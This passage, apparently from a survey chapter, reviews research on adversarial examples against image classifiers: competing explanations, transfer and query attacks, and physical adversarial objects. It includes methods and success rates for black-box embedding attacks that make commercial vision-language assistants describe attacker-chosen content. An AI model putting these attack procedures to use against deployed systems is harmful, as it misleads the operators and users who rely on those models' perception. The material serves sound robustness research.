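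To test whether perturbations contain such features, the researchers built a training set in which only those features could help a network learn to classify correctly. For each original training image, they picked a new class t, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary trained classifier output t, and stored the altered image with the label t. A photograph that still looked just like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on the original, unperturbed test photographs with their true labels.

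The researchers' blog post, also titled *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, reports 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. The new network had learned to recognise real dogs from a training set in which every picture labelled "dog" looked like something else to a person.

The result is most striking when the new classes follow a fixed rule, such as when every dog becomes a cat and every cat becomes a bird. A network that learned from the visible objects would call the dogs in the test set cats, and its accuracy would fall towards zero, well below guessing. To get a test dog right, the network has to rely on the faint patterns that the perturbations added to the pictures labelled "dog", and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of dogs. The perturbations therefore can't be only meaningless flaws of the first classifier, because a second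 network learned something from them about clean photographs.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features instead. For each training photograph, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same values for both. They then gave the adjusted image the training photograph's label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was accurate on clean test images and had some robust accuracy. When they used an ordinary network to make the images, the new network was still accurate on clean images but had almost no robust accuracy. Changing the training data was therefore enough to change the new network's robustness, without training it adversarially.

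Nakkiran replied by constructing adversarial examples that do not rely on non-robust features. A network trained on them learns nothing that carries over to clean photographs. The original researchers accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, but maintain that useful non-robust features exist and that a classifier free to use them will stay vulnerable. Goh objected to the definition, because a useful robust feature combined with a useless non-robust one can count as useful and non-robust. The original researchers answer that a network trained on perturbations of that kind would have failed on clean photographs, and theirs did not.

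*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later questioned how real non-robust features are by testing them in three methods that learn from images without class labels: contrastive learning, which matches different views of the same picture; masked image modelling, which fills in missing parts; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Non-robust features were of little use in any of them, whereas robust features and ordinary photographs worked well across methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that suit one way of learning. Encoders they trained without labels on robust features alone were still largely non-robust under AutoAttack, so removing non-robust features from the data does not reliably produce a robust network.

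This weakens the claim that vulnerability comes from the photographs alone, because which patterns are useful also depends on the training method. The relabelling result still holds for classifiers trained on labels, which are the ones attackers usually face.

### How much of image space each label takes up

A third group of explanations starts from the number of dimensions. Suppose the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image were pure noise, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A classifier calls an image "bright" if the values add up to more than 1,536 and "dark" otherwise. The standard deviation of the sum is √(3,072/12) = 16, so a typical image's sum is about 16 from the boundary. Adding 16/3,072 ≈ 0.005 to every value in a typical dark image, little more than one step on the 0–255 pixel scale, is enough to change its label to "bright". Nearly all the images lie close to the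 boundary because the average of so many values varies little from image to image.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews several proofs that generalise this effect, each of which depends on an assumption about how images are distributed. One assumes that the data lie on concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, where even the best possible classifier has adversarial examples. Another covers any classifier, but only for artificial images that a smooth function generates from Gaussian random numbers. A third covers even perfect classifiers, provided that the images spread over the whole cube of possible pixel values and no class packs its images too densely into one part of it. Other proofs require that the classifier actually mislabel the altered image, so they apply only to classifiers that already make some errors without an attack.

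Adversarial examples are not inevitable, however, if each class occupies a small enough region. In the example above, an attacker would need to make much larger changes if every "dark" image were nearly black and every "bright" one nearly white. Photographs are very different from pure noise, so the proofs do not establish whether a robust classifier for photographs could exist. People can recognise the altered pictures, which suggests that it could.

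Salvatore and colleagues study a different quantity, the size of the region to which a network gives each label. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all possible images that it assigns to c with high confidence:

{x in [0,1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}

D is the number of values in an image. To sample this set, the procedure starts from random noise, follows the gradient that raises the probability of class c, clips the pixels to the valid range, and stops once the probability passes 0.9. Repeating this from many random starting points produces a collection of images, whose dimension is then estimated.

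Their main measure, the participation ratio, counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction, the ratio is

(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

The ratio is 3 for variances of 1, 1 and 1, but 1.4 for variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1, because most of the variation in the second case lies along one line. A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and gives a lower bound when there are too few samples.

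They applied these measures to ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers, and to CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. For CLIP, the set contains every image whose similarity to a given caption is at least 0.6. This threshold is strict, because a real photograph usually scores about 0.3 against a simple caption.

| Model and image size | Values per image | Participation ratio, model's set | Participation ratio, photographs |
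|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, room captions, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension was at least 500 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. The researchers conclude that a network's "cat" region fills so much of image space that any picture, including one of a dog, lies very close to it. An attacker therefore needs only a small change to reach it.

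The result is not limited to ordinary classifiers, since CLIP was trained without a fixed list of classes. The researchers also gave CLIP a caption of random letters. The set for that caption had about the same dimension as the set for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise. No real picture matches random letters, so the high dimension doesn't come from the variety of real bedrooms.

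To connect dimension with distance, the researchers replaced the real set by an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The first term shrinks steadily as d grows. In a simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids of low dimension to about 50 for those of full dimension. Two random images have an expected squared distance of 512. Even a squared distance of 50 means a length of about 7, however, while a perturbation of 8/255 in every value has a length of only 1.74. The ellipsoid shows that higher dimension brings the set closer, but not that it brings the set within an attacker's usual budget.

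The researchers then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench collection. Networks with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower dimension, although their designers had not trained them to lower it, and gradient ascent from random noise had to travel further to reach these sets. A similar pattern appeared on ImageNet. In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, people could recognise samples from a few classes. The sets for three of these classes in one network, horse, dog and deer, had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. The researchers argue that robustness therefore requires shrinking these sets towards the dimension of natural images.

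A correlation across 18 networks and a simplified ellipsoid do not establish that high dimension causes vulnerability. Adversarial training changes many properties of a network at once, and lower dimension may be a side effect of making its answers change more slowly. A direct test would train networks to have lower-dimensional sets and check whether this raised robust accuracy. The correlation is also imperfect. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, so considerable robustness is possible with sets of very high dimension.

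The way the dimension is measured complicates the interpretation. Sampling begins with noise that already varies in all 3,072 directions and stops as soon as the network is confident. If the samples travel only a short distance, they keep most of that variation, so the measured dimension and the distance travelled are not independent evidence. The 0.9 threshold is also higher than the 60–70% confidence that robust networks usually give to test photographs they classify correctly, but lower than the 95% or more that ordinary networks often give. The comparison with people uses the variation among actual photographs, but people also recognise drawings and noisy pictures, so the set of images a person would call a cat is wider than a collection of cat photographs.

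Salvatore and colleagues see their results as a problem for the non-robust features explanation, because robust networks appear to shrink the whole region for a class instead of only ignoring particular patterns. But the results are compatible with that explanation, since a network that stops responding to thousands of faint patterns will also stop giving confident labels to many of the noise images that contain them.

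### Interference between features inside a network

The fourth explanation concerns how networks store features. In this research, a feature is a direction in the list of numbers that a layer produces, and it is strongly active when the list points in that direction. A layer with n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent many more features by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart. Activating one then lowers the reading of each of the other two by half the strength of that activation, since cos 120° = −0.5.

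Interference between overlapping features does little harm on ordinary images, because only a few features are active at once and the network can learn to suppress small false readings. An attacker, however, can activate many features together. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.1. Activating each by only 0.05 raises the "cat" reading by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, even though the picture looks no more like a cat than before.

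Elhage and colleagues proposed a link between superposition and adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks with known features. As superposition formed, the networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since there are other convincing explanations.

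Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 internal units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by varying how often each feature appeared in the data, because networks pack features more tightly when each one is rarer. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features arranged themselves in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced the number of features per dimension. In the networks they compared, ordinary training left about twice as much average interference as adversarial training.

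Gorton and Lewis had no way to control superposition in a full-sized network, so there they could test only whether making a network more robust reduces superposition. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the internal layers of ResNet18 networks that had been trained on ImageNet against perturbations of different sizes. A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild a layer's numbers from a small number of active features, and it should do this less accurately when superposition is greater. The autoencoders were more accurate on the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis could not think of a reason for this other than reduced superposition, but adversarial training may simplify a network's internal numbers in ways that have nothing to do with overlapping features.

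They also counted active features in an autoencoder for ResNet18's final stage. Clean images activated 126 on average, FGSM images 128 and PGD images 351. The increase under PGD is what we would expect from interference, but FGSM images barely differed from clean ones at that stage. The researchers also interpret the relabelling experiment differently. They think perturbations contain interfering combinations of parts of the network that are useful on real images, and that a new network can learn from those combinations.

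Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derive which perturbation interference should produce. Their artificial task gives each class its own group of input values, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the inputs into m internal numbers with a matrix Wₑ, then scores each class c with a vector w_c. Under an L2 budget, the perturbation that most raises class k relative to class j is

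δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

When m is smaller than the number of classes, the class vectors overlap, and the formula changes inputs from classes unrelated to j or k. PGD found almost the same perturbations, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means an identical direction). This agreement is nearly automatic in a linear network, because the formula is also the gradient of the difference between the two scores.

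In a control experiment, the network had as many internal numbers as classes and learned vectors at right angles to one another. In 1,000 attempts, no adversarial example was found at any perturbation size tested. The attacker could change the label only by changing which class truly had the largest total. Superposition is therefore enough to create adversarial examples in a network that otherwise has none. Networks trained on similar data also developed similar overlaps, which would help explain why the same perturbation often works on more than one model.

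In one experiment, researchers inserted a narrow layer of m numbers before the last layer of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. A perturbation that changed the label from truck to car also lowered the horse score and raised the ship score, as expected from the overlaps between the class vectors. The researchers measured the correlation between these overlaps and each perturbation's effect on the class scores, leaving out the original and target classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with m = 2 and 0.16 with m = 10, which gives the ten classes enough room to avoid overlap. The narrowest layer also cut accuracy on unperturbed images from 89.3% to 58.7%.

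Interference between class vectors explains the structure of attacks well only when a network has too few dimensions. A network can run short of dimensions even without a deliberately narrow layer. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 ImageNet scores from 512 numbers. Stronger weight decay, a common way to keep weights small during training, can also reduce how many dimensions a network uses. In the CIFAR-10 transformers, it cut that number from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. Overlaps in earlier layers may also matter, but they are harder to measure because nobody knows in advance which features those layers contain.

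The superposition explanation partly conflicts with that of Ilyas and colleagues, who treat robustness as a property of a feature in the data. Under superposition, the same feature may be robust in a network that stores it separately and brittle in one where it overlaps with others. If that is right, a network with more capacity could keep the feature without the weakness, whereas it would have to stop using a feature that is brittle in the photographs.

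### Confident labels for images that people cannot read

Networks also fail in the opposite way, keeping a label when a person would give it up. In 2015 Nguyen and colleagues published images that were unrecognisable to people but that networks classified with high confidence. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, starts from real photographs and requires a large perturbation that leaves the label unchanged:

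‖x′ − x‖₂ > ε and f(x′) = y

Here ε is the minimum size of the perturbation instead of the maximum. The attack lowers the loss for the correct label and moves the altered image back out to distance ε whenever it gets closer than that to the original. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations reached an L2 norm of about 16, roughly nine times the norm of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255. The objects turned into coloured noise, but the classifier still gave every image its original label with close to 100% confidence.

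Borji showed such images to five people, who could pick one of the ten classes or answer "cannot tell":

| Minimum L2 distance | Correct answers, people | "Cannot tell" | Correct answers, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original image) | 85% | 7% | 100% |
| 5 | 63% | 11% | 100% |
| 8 | 37% | 37% | 100% |
| 12 | 9% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 8% | 83% | 100% |

The study was a small pilot. The last row is based on only 12 judgements, and the 95% confidence interval for its share of correct answers is 0 to 25%. The gap between people and the classifier is still too large to attribute to chance.

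Other models served as a second check. On CIFAR-10, a separately trained network recognised 48.5% of the altered images at a distance of 16, compared with 14.5% of images with random noise of the same length, so the attack left the objects more recognisable than random noise did. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the result was the opposite, with CLIP recognising 33% of the images under the largest attack and 61% under equally large random noise.

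According to Borji's summary, earlier studies of deliberately altered or naturally degraded images also found systematic differences between people and models, whether the viewers had limited or unlimited time. In the pilot, people could answer that they recognised nothing. An ordinary classifier has no such option and must divide its probability among the listed classes, so it always gives some label. But the network did not have to be nearly 100% confident, because it could have spread the probability over all ten classes.

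Of the explanations for small perturbations, geometry fits this failure best, since Salvatore and colleagues found that the regions where a network is confident extend deep into noise. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 45% also kept the original label on all the dissolved images, so resistance to small perturbations had not removed those regions. The other explanations could also contribute, as non-robust features could keep the score for "truck" high after the visible truck has gone, and near-linear scores could keep rising far from any photograph.

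## Attacks on models whose weights the attacker cannot see

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights private, so an outsider cannot compute the gradients that PGD and similar attacks need. The attacker can instead compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called a transfer attack. The other option is a query attack, in which the attacker sends the target many slightly different pictures and uses its outputs to improve the perturbation. A transfer attack needs no contact with the target before the final picture, while a query attack may take thousands of queries for each picture.

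### Crafting on one model, attacking another

The attacker begins with a surrogate, a model that performs the same or a similar task and whose weights they have. They can download one trained on ImageNet, or train their own on pictures labeled by the target. They run a gradient attack on the surrogate, save the altered picture as an ordinary image file, and submit it to the target.

A perturbation computed on a surrogate model can fool the target even when the two models' gradients agree only slightly. Suppose the target's score is linear, with weights of equal size, and the surrogate's gradient has the right sign for 55% of the pixel values. The wrong changes to the other 45% cancel an equal number of right ones, so the perturbation moves the target's score 10% as far as a white-box attack would. On an ImageNet photograph, that is still about 39 times the effect of random noise of the same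 size, compared with 388 times for the white-box attack.

Separately trained models may agree because they rely on the same faint patterns in the photographs, or because their features overlap in similar ways. Both possibilities draw on explanations in the previous section.

Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. An untargeted attack succeeds if the correct class's score falls below any other, so the surrogate and the target model don't have to agree on which wrong class scores highest. A targeted attack has to raise one chosen class's score above all the others, and the perturbation direction that does this depends more on the particular network.

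Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared untargeted and targeted attacks in a benchmark of published transfer attacks. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and an L∞ budget of 16/255, four times the usual budget for white-box tests on ImageNet. In one test, they computed perturbations on four convolutional networks together and applied them to four vision transformers. Convolutional networks are an older type that slides small filters across the picture. The untargeted attack made the transformers mislabel between 32% and 68% of the pictures. The targeted attack produced the chosen label on fewer than 1%, although it ran for 300 steps instead of 10.

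### What makes a perturbation carry over

A stronger attack on the surrogate can be a weaker attack on the target. The benchmark's results for two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, show this in the first two rows:

| Attack | Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | ResNet-50 | 49.2% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| FGSM, ten steps | ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
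| Momentum and random resizing | ResNet-50 | 98.7% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| Momentum on an ensemble | Four networks, including ResNet-50 | 99.4% | 32.2% | 65.3% |
| OPS | ResNet-50 | 99.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

An attack that takes ten gradient steps fools the surrogate almost every time, but it fools the target less often than a single-step attack does. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the repeated steps follow small irregularities in the surrogate's loss that the target's loss doesn't share.

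Momentum reduces the effect of these irregularities by carrying over part of the earlier gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

The attacker then steps along the sign of gₜ₊₁. The factor μ sets how much of the previous g to keep, and dividing each gradient by its L1 norm stops one large gradient from dominating the rest. A direction that recurs across steps builds up in g, while one that appears once and then reverses mostly cancels.

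Varying the input works on the same principle. Before each gradient calculation, the attacker randomly resizes, shifts, crops or masks the picture, so that only changes that survive these alterations accumulate. OPS, the most successful untargeted attack in the benchmark, combines such transformations with random noise. Ensemble attacks vary the model instead, averaging the outputs or losses of several surrogates to favour perturbations that work on all of them. Surrogates that differ from one another work better. In the benchmark, an ensemble made by randomly disabling parts of a single network did worse than one made of separate networks.

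Other methods look for a flat maximum, a perturbation whose neighbours also have a high loss. The target's loss surface is somewhat shifted from the surrogate's, so a perturbation at a narrow peak on the surrogate may miss the corresponding peak on the target. One such attack, MEF, had success rates of 68.4% on ViT and 88.3% on Swin using a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

The benchmark also casts doubt on some of the progress that earlier papers claimed. Variance tuning, which corrects each gradient using those of nearby points, had an average success rate of 52.7%. Two later gradient methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged only 36.3% and 39.9% under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers, such as leaving out strong earlier attacks or comparing a method that varies the input image only with methods that don't. They add that many papers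 test perturbations stored as decimals, although a real attacker has to save an image file with whole-number colour values. Many recent attacks also compute several gradients per step, and the researchers ask for papers to report this extra computation.

The benchmark's averages include the surrogate, on which attacks almost always succeed. Without it, the average for ten-step FGSM falls from 27.7% to 21.7%. An adversarially trained network mislabelled about 40% of the pictures under each of one-step FGSM, ten-step FGSM and momentum, so it probably mislabels many of them without any attack. The text describes the Everywhere Attack as the best targeted method based on varied inputs, but L2T, an attack designed for untargeted use, has a higher average in the results (56.6% against 41.3%). Against the adversarially trained network, OPS succeeded on 45.2% of pictures and every other targeted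 attack on 0.3% or fewer.

### Learning from the target's answers

Some services return a probability or score for each class, which an attacker can use to estimate the gradient. The direct way is to raise one pixel value slightly, lower it slightly, and compare the two losses. This takes two queries per value, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for an ImageNet photograph. Ten steps of PGD on the photograph would take about three million queries.

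Random directions are cheaper. The attacker draws a pattern u that covers the whole picture, with every entry +1 or −1, and queries the target at x + σu and x − σu for some small σ. The difference between the two losses, divided by 2σ, is approximately Σⱼ gⱼuⱼ, where g is the unknown gradient. Multiplying this by uᵢ gives

gᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ gⱼuⱼuᵢ

The first term is the wanted value, and the rest is noise that averages to zero over many random patterns. A few dozen patterns give a poor estimate of each value, but the estimate as a whole points uphill often enough for PGD to make progress. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used a version of this method for targeted attacks on an ImageNet network, with an L∞ budget of 0.05. The attacks succeeded on 99.2% of the photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries.

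Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, picks a random square of the image and shifts each colour channel there up or down by the full budget. The attacker keeps the change if it moves the model's output closer to a mistake and discards it otherwise. The squares start large and shrink over the attack. Each query can improve the attack immediately, and a solid square affects a convolutional network's filters more than scattered pixels do. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who designed Square Attack, tested untargeted attacks on ImageNet with a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Almost none failed, and the successful ones took an average of 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16, though targeted attacks take many more.

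If the target returns only a label, a small change to the picture usually leaves that label unchanged. The attacker therefore starts from a picture that the target already labels differently from the original, such as random noise or a photograph of another object. Each step of Boundary Attack combines a random sideways move with a short move towards the original, and the attacker keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. The picture moves along the boundary between the right and wrong labels while the perturbation shrinks. Most steps make little or no progress, and a single ImageNet photograph can take hundreds of thousands of queries.

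HopSkipJump extracts more information from each label. The attacker starts with the original picture and a misclassified one, and finds the boundary between them by bisection. This means testing the picture halfway between the two, keeping the half that contains the change of label, and repeating. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the starting distance. At the boundary, the attacker adds small random patterns to the picture, one at a time, and notes which give a wrong label. Adding those patterns together and subtracting the others gives a direction that points roughly straight across the boundary. The attacker steps in that direction and bisects back towards the original, ending the round at a point closer to it. The published version uses 100√t random patterns in round t, so 30 rounds take about 11,000 queries, plus those for the bisections.

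A targeted attack that sees only labels can need a very large number of queries when the perturbation's size is capped. When Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues hid the scores, their success rate fell only to 90%, but the median number of queries rose to 2.7 million. An operator who charges for each picture or limits their number can make such an attack impractical, and thousands of nearly identical pictures from one account are easy to notice. Rounding the scores also hides the small differences an attacker uses to estimate gradients. An attacker can reduce the number of queries by starting with a perturbation transferred from another model, which may already move the picture most of the way to the decision boundary.

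### Models that match or describe pictures

Many systems now label pictures without a fixed list of classes. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's embedding. A large vision-language model instead passes the image encoder's output to a language model, which describes the picture or answers questions about it.

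An attacker who wants such a model to see something else can aim at the embedding. Given a source picture x and a target picture x′, the attack looks for

maximise cos(f(x + δ), f(x′)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where f is an open image encoder such as CLIP's. If a closed model's encoder has learned to represent objects in a similar way, it too will place the altered picture near the target, and the language model will describe what the encoder passes on. The attacker needs neither the closed model's weights nor its list of possible answers.

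Earlier attacks of this kind rarely worked on commercial models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which combined several open CLIP encoders and compared random crops of the pictures instead of whole pictures. Matching whole pictures gave the highest similarity on the open encoders but the lowest success rate on the closed models, so overfitting to the surrogate models is a problem here too.

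The researchers asked each commercial model to caption both the altered picture and the target picture. An attack counted as a success if a language model rated the similarity of the two captions above 0.3. On 100 pictures, the success rates were:

| Model | Budget 16/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 46% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 5% | 1% |

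At 16/255, M-Attack also reached 95% on GPT-4.5, 94% on o1 and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A similarity of 0.3 is a lenient standard, since a caption could meet it by matching only part of the target's content, so Li and colleagues also labelled each target picture with several keywords and counted how many appeared in the model's description. GPT-4o's descriptions contained at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of the pictures, but all the keywords for only 13%.

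Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found a weakness in M-Attack. Its gradients from two consecutive crops had a cosine similarity of almost zero, even when the crops shared most of their pixels. A vision transformer's grid of patches is fixed, so moving the crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch. Their successor, M-Attack-V2, raised the similarity to about 0.2 by averaging over several crops at each step and using steadier targets and a form of momentum.

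They tested both attacks at 16/255 on newer models, using the same threshold of 0.3 and GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge:

| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, all keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 48% |

In tests with different step sizes, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 90–100% of pictures against Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At 8/255, its success rate on the three GPT-6 models fell to 44–51%, and at 4/255 no attack exceeded 20% on them. Adding two open encoders of other types to the CLIP ensemble raised the rates at 16/255 to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol, which fits the benchmark's finding that varied surrogates help.

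Reasoning about an image added little protection in the one reported case. OpenAI's o3, which can examine an image as part of its reasoning, described the attacker's target content 98% of the time. It sometimes detected suspicious marks in the image but still described the target.

These percentages are approximate. With 100 pairs of pictures, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. For the full M-Attack-V2 method on GPT-6 Astra, Zhao and colleagues list 60% in the main comparison, 68% in a test of the method's components and 69% in a test of step sizes. For GPT-6 Luna, the corresponding figures are 76%, 58% and 72%. They queried the models with default sampling, so the same picture can get a different description each time it is submitted. One of the models under attack also served as the judge.

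The original M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two papers reporting these results used different judges, so the exact differences mean little, but the results don't suggest that newer models are more robust in general.

The attacks' rankings also vary between papers. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) introduces a competing method and reports that M-Attack had targeted success rates of only 4.4% to 23.1% on open vision-language models, including BLIP-2 and LLaVA-NeXT. An older method, AdvDiffVLM, did better than M-Attack on both. Yet Li and colleagues had measured AdvDiffVLM at no more than 2% on commercial models, and Zhao and colleagues measured SGHA-Attack at 1–3%. Zhao and colleagues had to replace some of SGHA-Attack's images because its designers had not released them. Each group found its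 own method far more successful, using different models and different measures of success.

### Whether more training data helps

CLIP and its successors learn from hundreds of millions or billions of images, compared with 1.2 million for an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether training on more images makes models harder to fool. They compared 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, including ResNet-50, vision transformers, CLIP, SigLIP (a later model of the same type) and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels.

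They used six types of attack:

- random changes of colour, contrast or brightness;
- two kinds of geometric mask laid over the picture;
- added objects from COCO, another image collection;
- the corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich, such as blur and snow;
- artistic renditions of the objects.

These are closer to natural damage than to the perturbations above, though the study calls them black-box attacks. They don't use a gradient, a surrogate or the target's outputs, and their size has no limit. The study's results don't show how the models would fare against transfer or query attacks.

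Taken alone, ten times more training data went with an attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and a model ten times larger went with a rate 13.4 points lower. But the larger models had usually also learned from more data. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both factors together:

success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters)

Ten times more data lowers the rate by less than half a point when model size is held fixed, so most of the apparent benefit of data came from model size.

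The researchers argue that curating training data matters more than its quantity. The largest DINOv2 model learned from 142 million selected images and had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images nearly matched it. One of them, SigLIP2-SO400, has nearly the same number of parameters, so model size doesn't explain why the extra data brought no advantage. Most CLIP models, which learn from captioned pictures collected from the web, did worse than expected for the amount of data they were trained on.

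DINOv2 and SigLIP also differ in how they learn, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of curation. A cleaner test would train the same network by the same method on curated and uncurated images. Within a single CLIP architecture, models trained on more data were almost always more robust. But Swinv2-L, a transformer trained on only 14 million labeled images, reached 16.8%, so architecture and training procedure can make up for a lot of missing data.

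Six people also classified pictures covered by one of the geometric masks, choosing among ten classes. With the mask at its most opaque, they got more than 93% right, while the best of the five models tested against them got about 87%. One of the two models closest to human performance was a ResNet-50 that the researchers had fine-tuned on masked pictures. It was also robust to masks of other shapes and sizes, but not to masks in new colours.

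## Adversarial patches, stickers and printed objects

In a digital attack, the attacker alters an image file that goes straight into the classifier. In a physical attack, the attacker alters an object, or puts something next to it, and someone else's camera takes the picture. The attacker chooses the colours on a surface but not the pixel values, which differ in every photograph of it.

### What a printed perturbation must survive

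Distance alone can erase a perturbation. Suppose the attacker brightens and darkens alternate pixels of a stop sign by 8 levels. From twice as far away, each camera pixel covers equal numbers of brightened and darkened spots, so the changes average to zero. Viewing angle, light, weather and dirt on the sign also alter the picture.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes three further limits on physical attacks. The attacker can't alter the background, whereas digital attacks usually spread their changes over the whole image. The changes must be strong enough for the camera to record, and printers reproduce some colours badly.

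Cars are also harder to fool because they photograph a sign many times as they approach it. If the car takes a majority vote over the frames, an attack that works in only a few of them fails. Kurakin and colleagues had shown in 2016 that printed adversarial images could still fool a classifier through a phone camera, but their camera faced the page almost head-on.

### Optimising over many views at once

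Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made the changes of view part of the attack. Their method, expectation over transformation, solves

maximise E[ log p(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original object, x′ the altered one and y* the label the attacker wants. Each t is a random change of view, such as a rotation, a different distance or dimmer light, and E is the average over all such changes. The first term rewards a high probability for y*, the second penalises visible differences between x and x′, and λ sets the balance between them.

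The program can't compute the average over every possible view, so at each step it samples a few dozen views and averages their gradients. As with the random resizing used in transfer attacks, only changes that help in most views build up.

The logarithm also penalizes patterns that work from only one side. If a pattern gives "rifle" a probability of 0.99 in one view and 0.01 in two others, its average log probability is −3.07. A pattern that gives 0.6 in all three views averages −0.51, so the attack selects it instead.

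For a solid object, the attacker optimises the colours of its surface. In a simple rendering, each pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so it is easy to propagate the gradient from the image back to those colours. Athalye and colleagues also simulated camera noise and the colour errors of their 3D printer.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" (Athalye et al., 2018) reports attacks on Inception v3, a laboratory classifier, with randomly chosen target labels. Altered flat images received the target label in 96.4% of random views, averaged over 1,000 images with 1,000 views each. For 200 pairs of a simulated 3D object and a target label, the average was 83.4%, with large differences between pairs. The paper also tested a 3D-printed turtle and baseball, using 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong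 label in 16 and recognised it in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and recognised it in 10. It labelled unaltered prints correctly every time.

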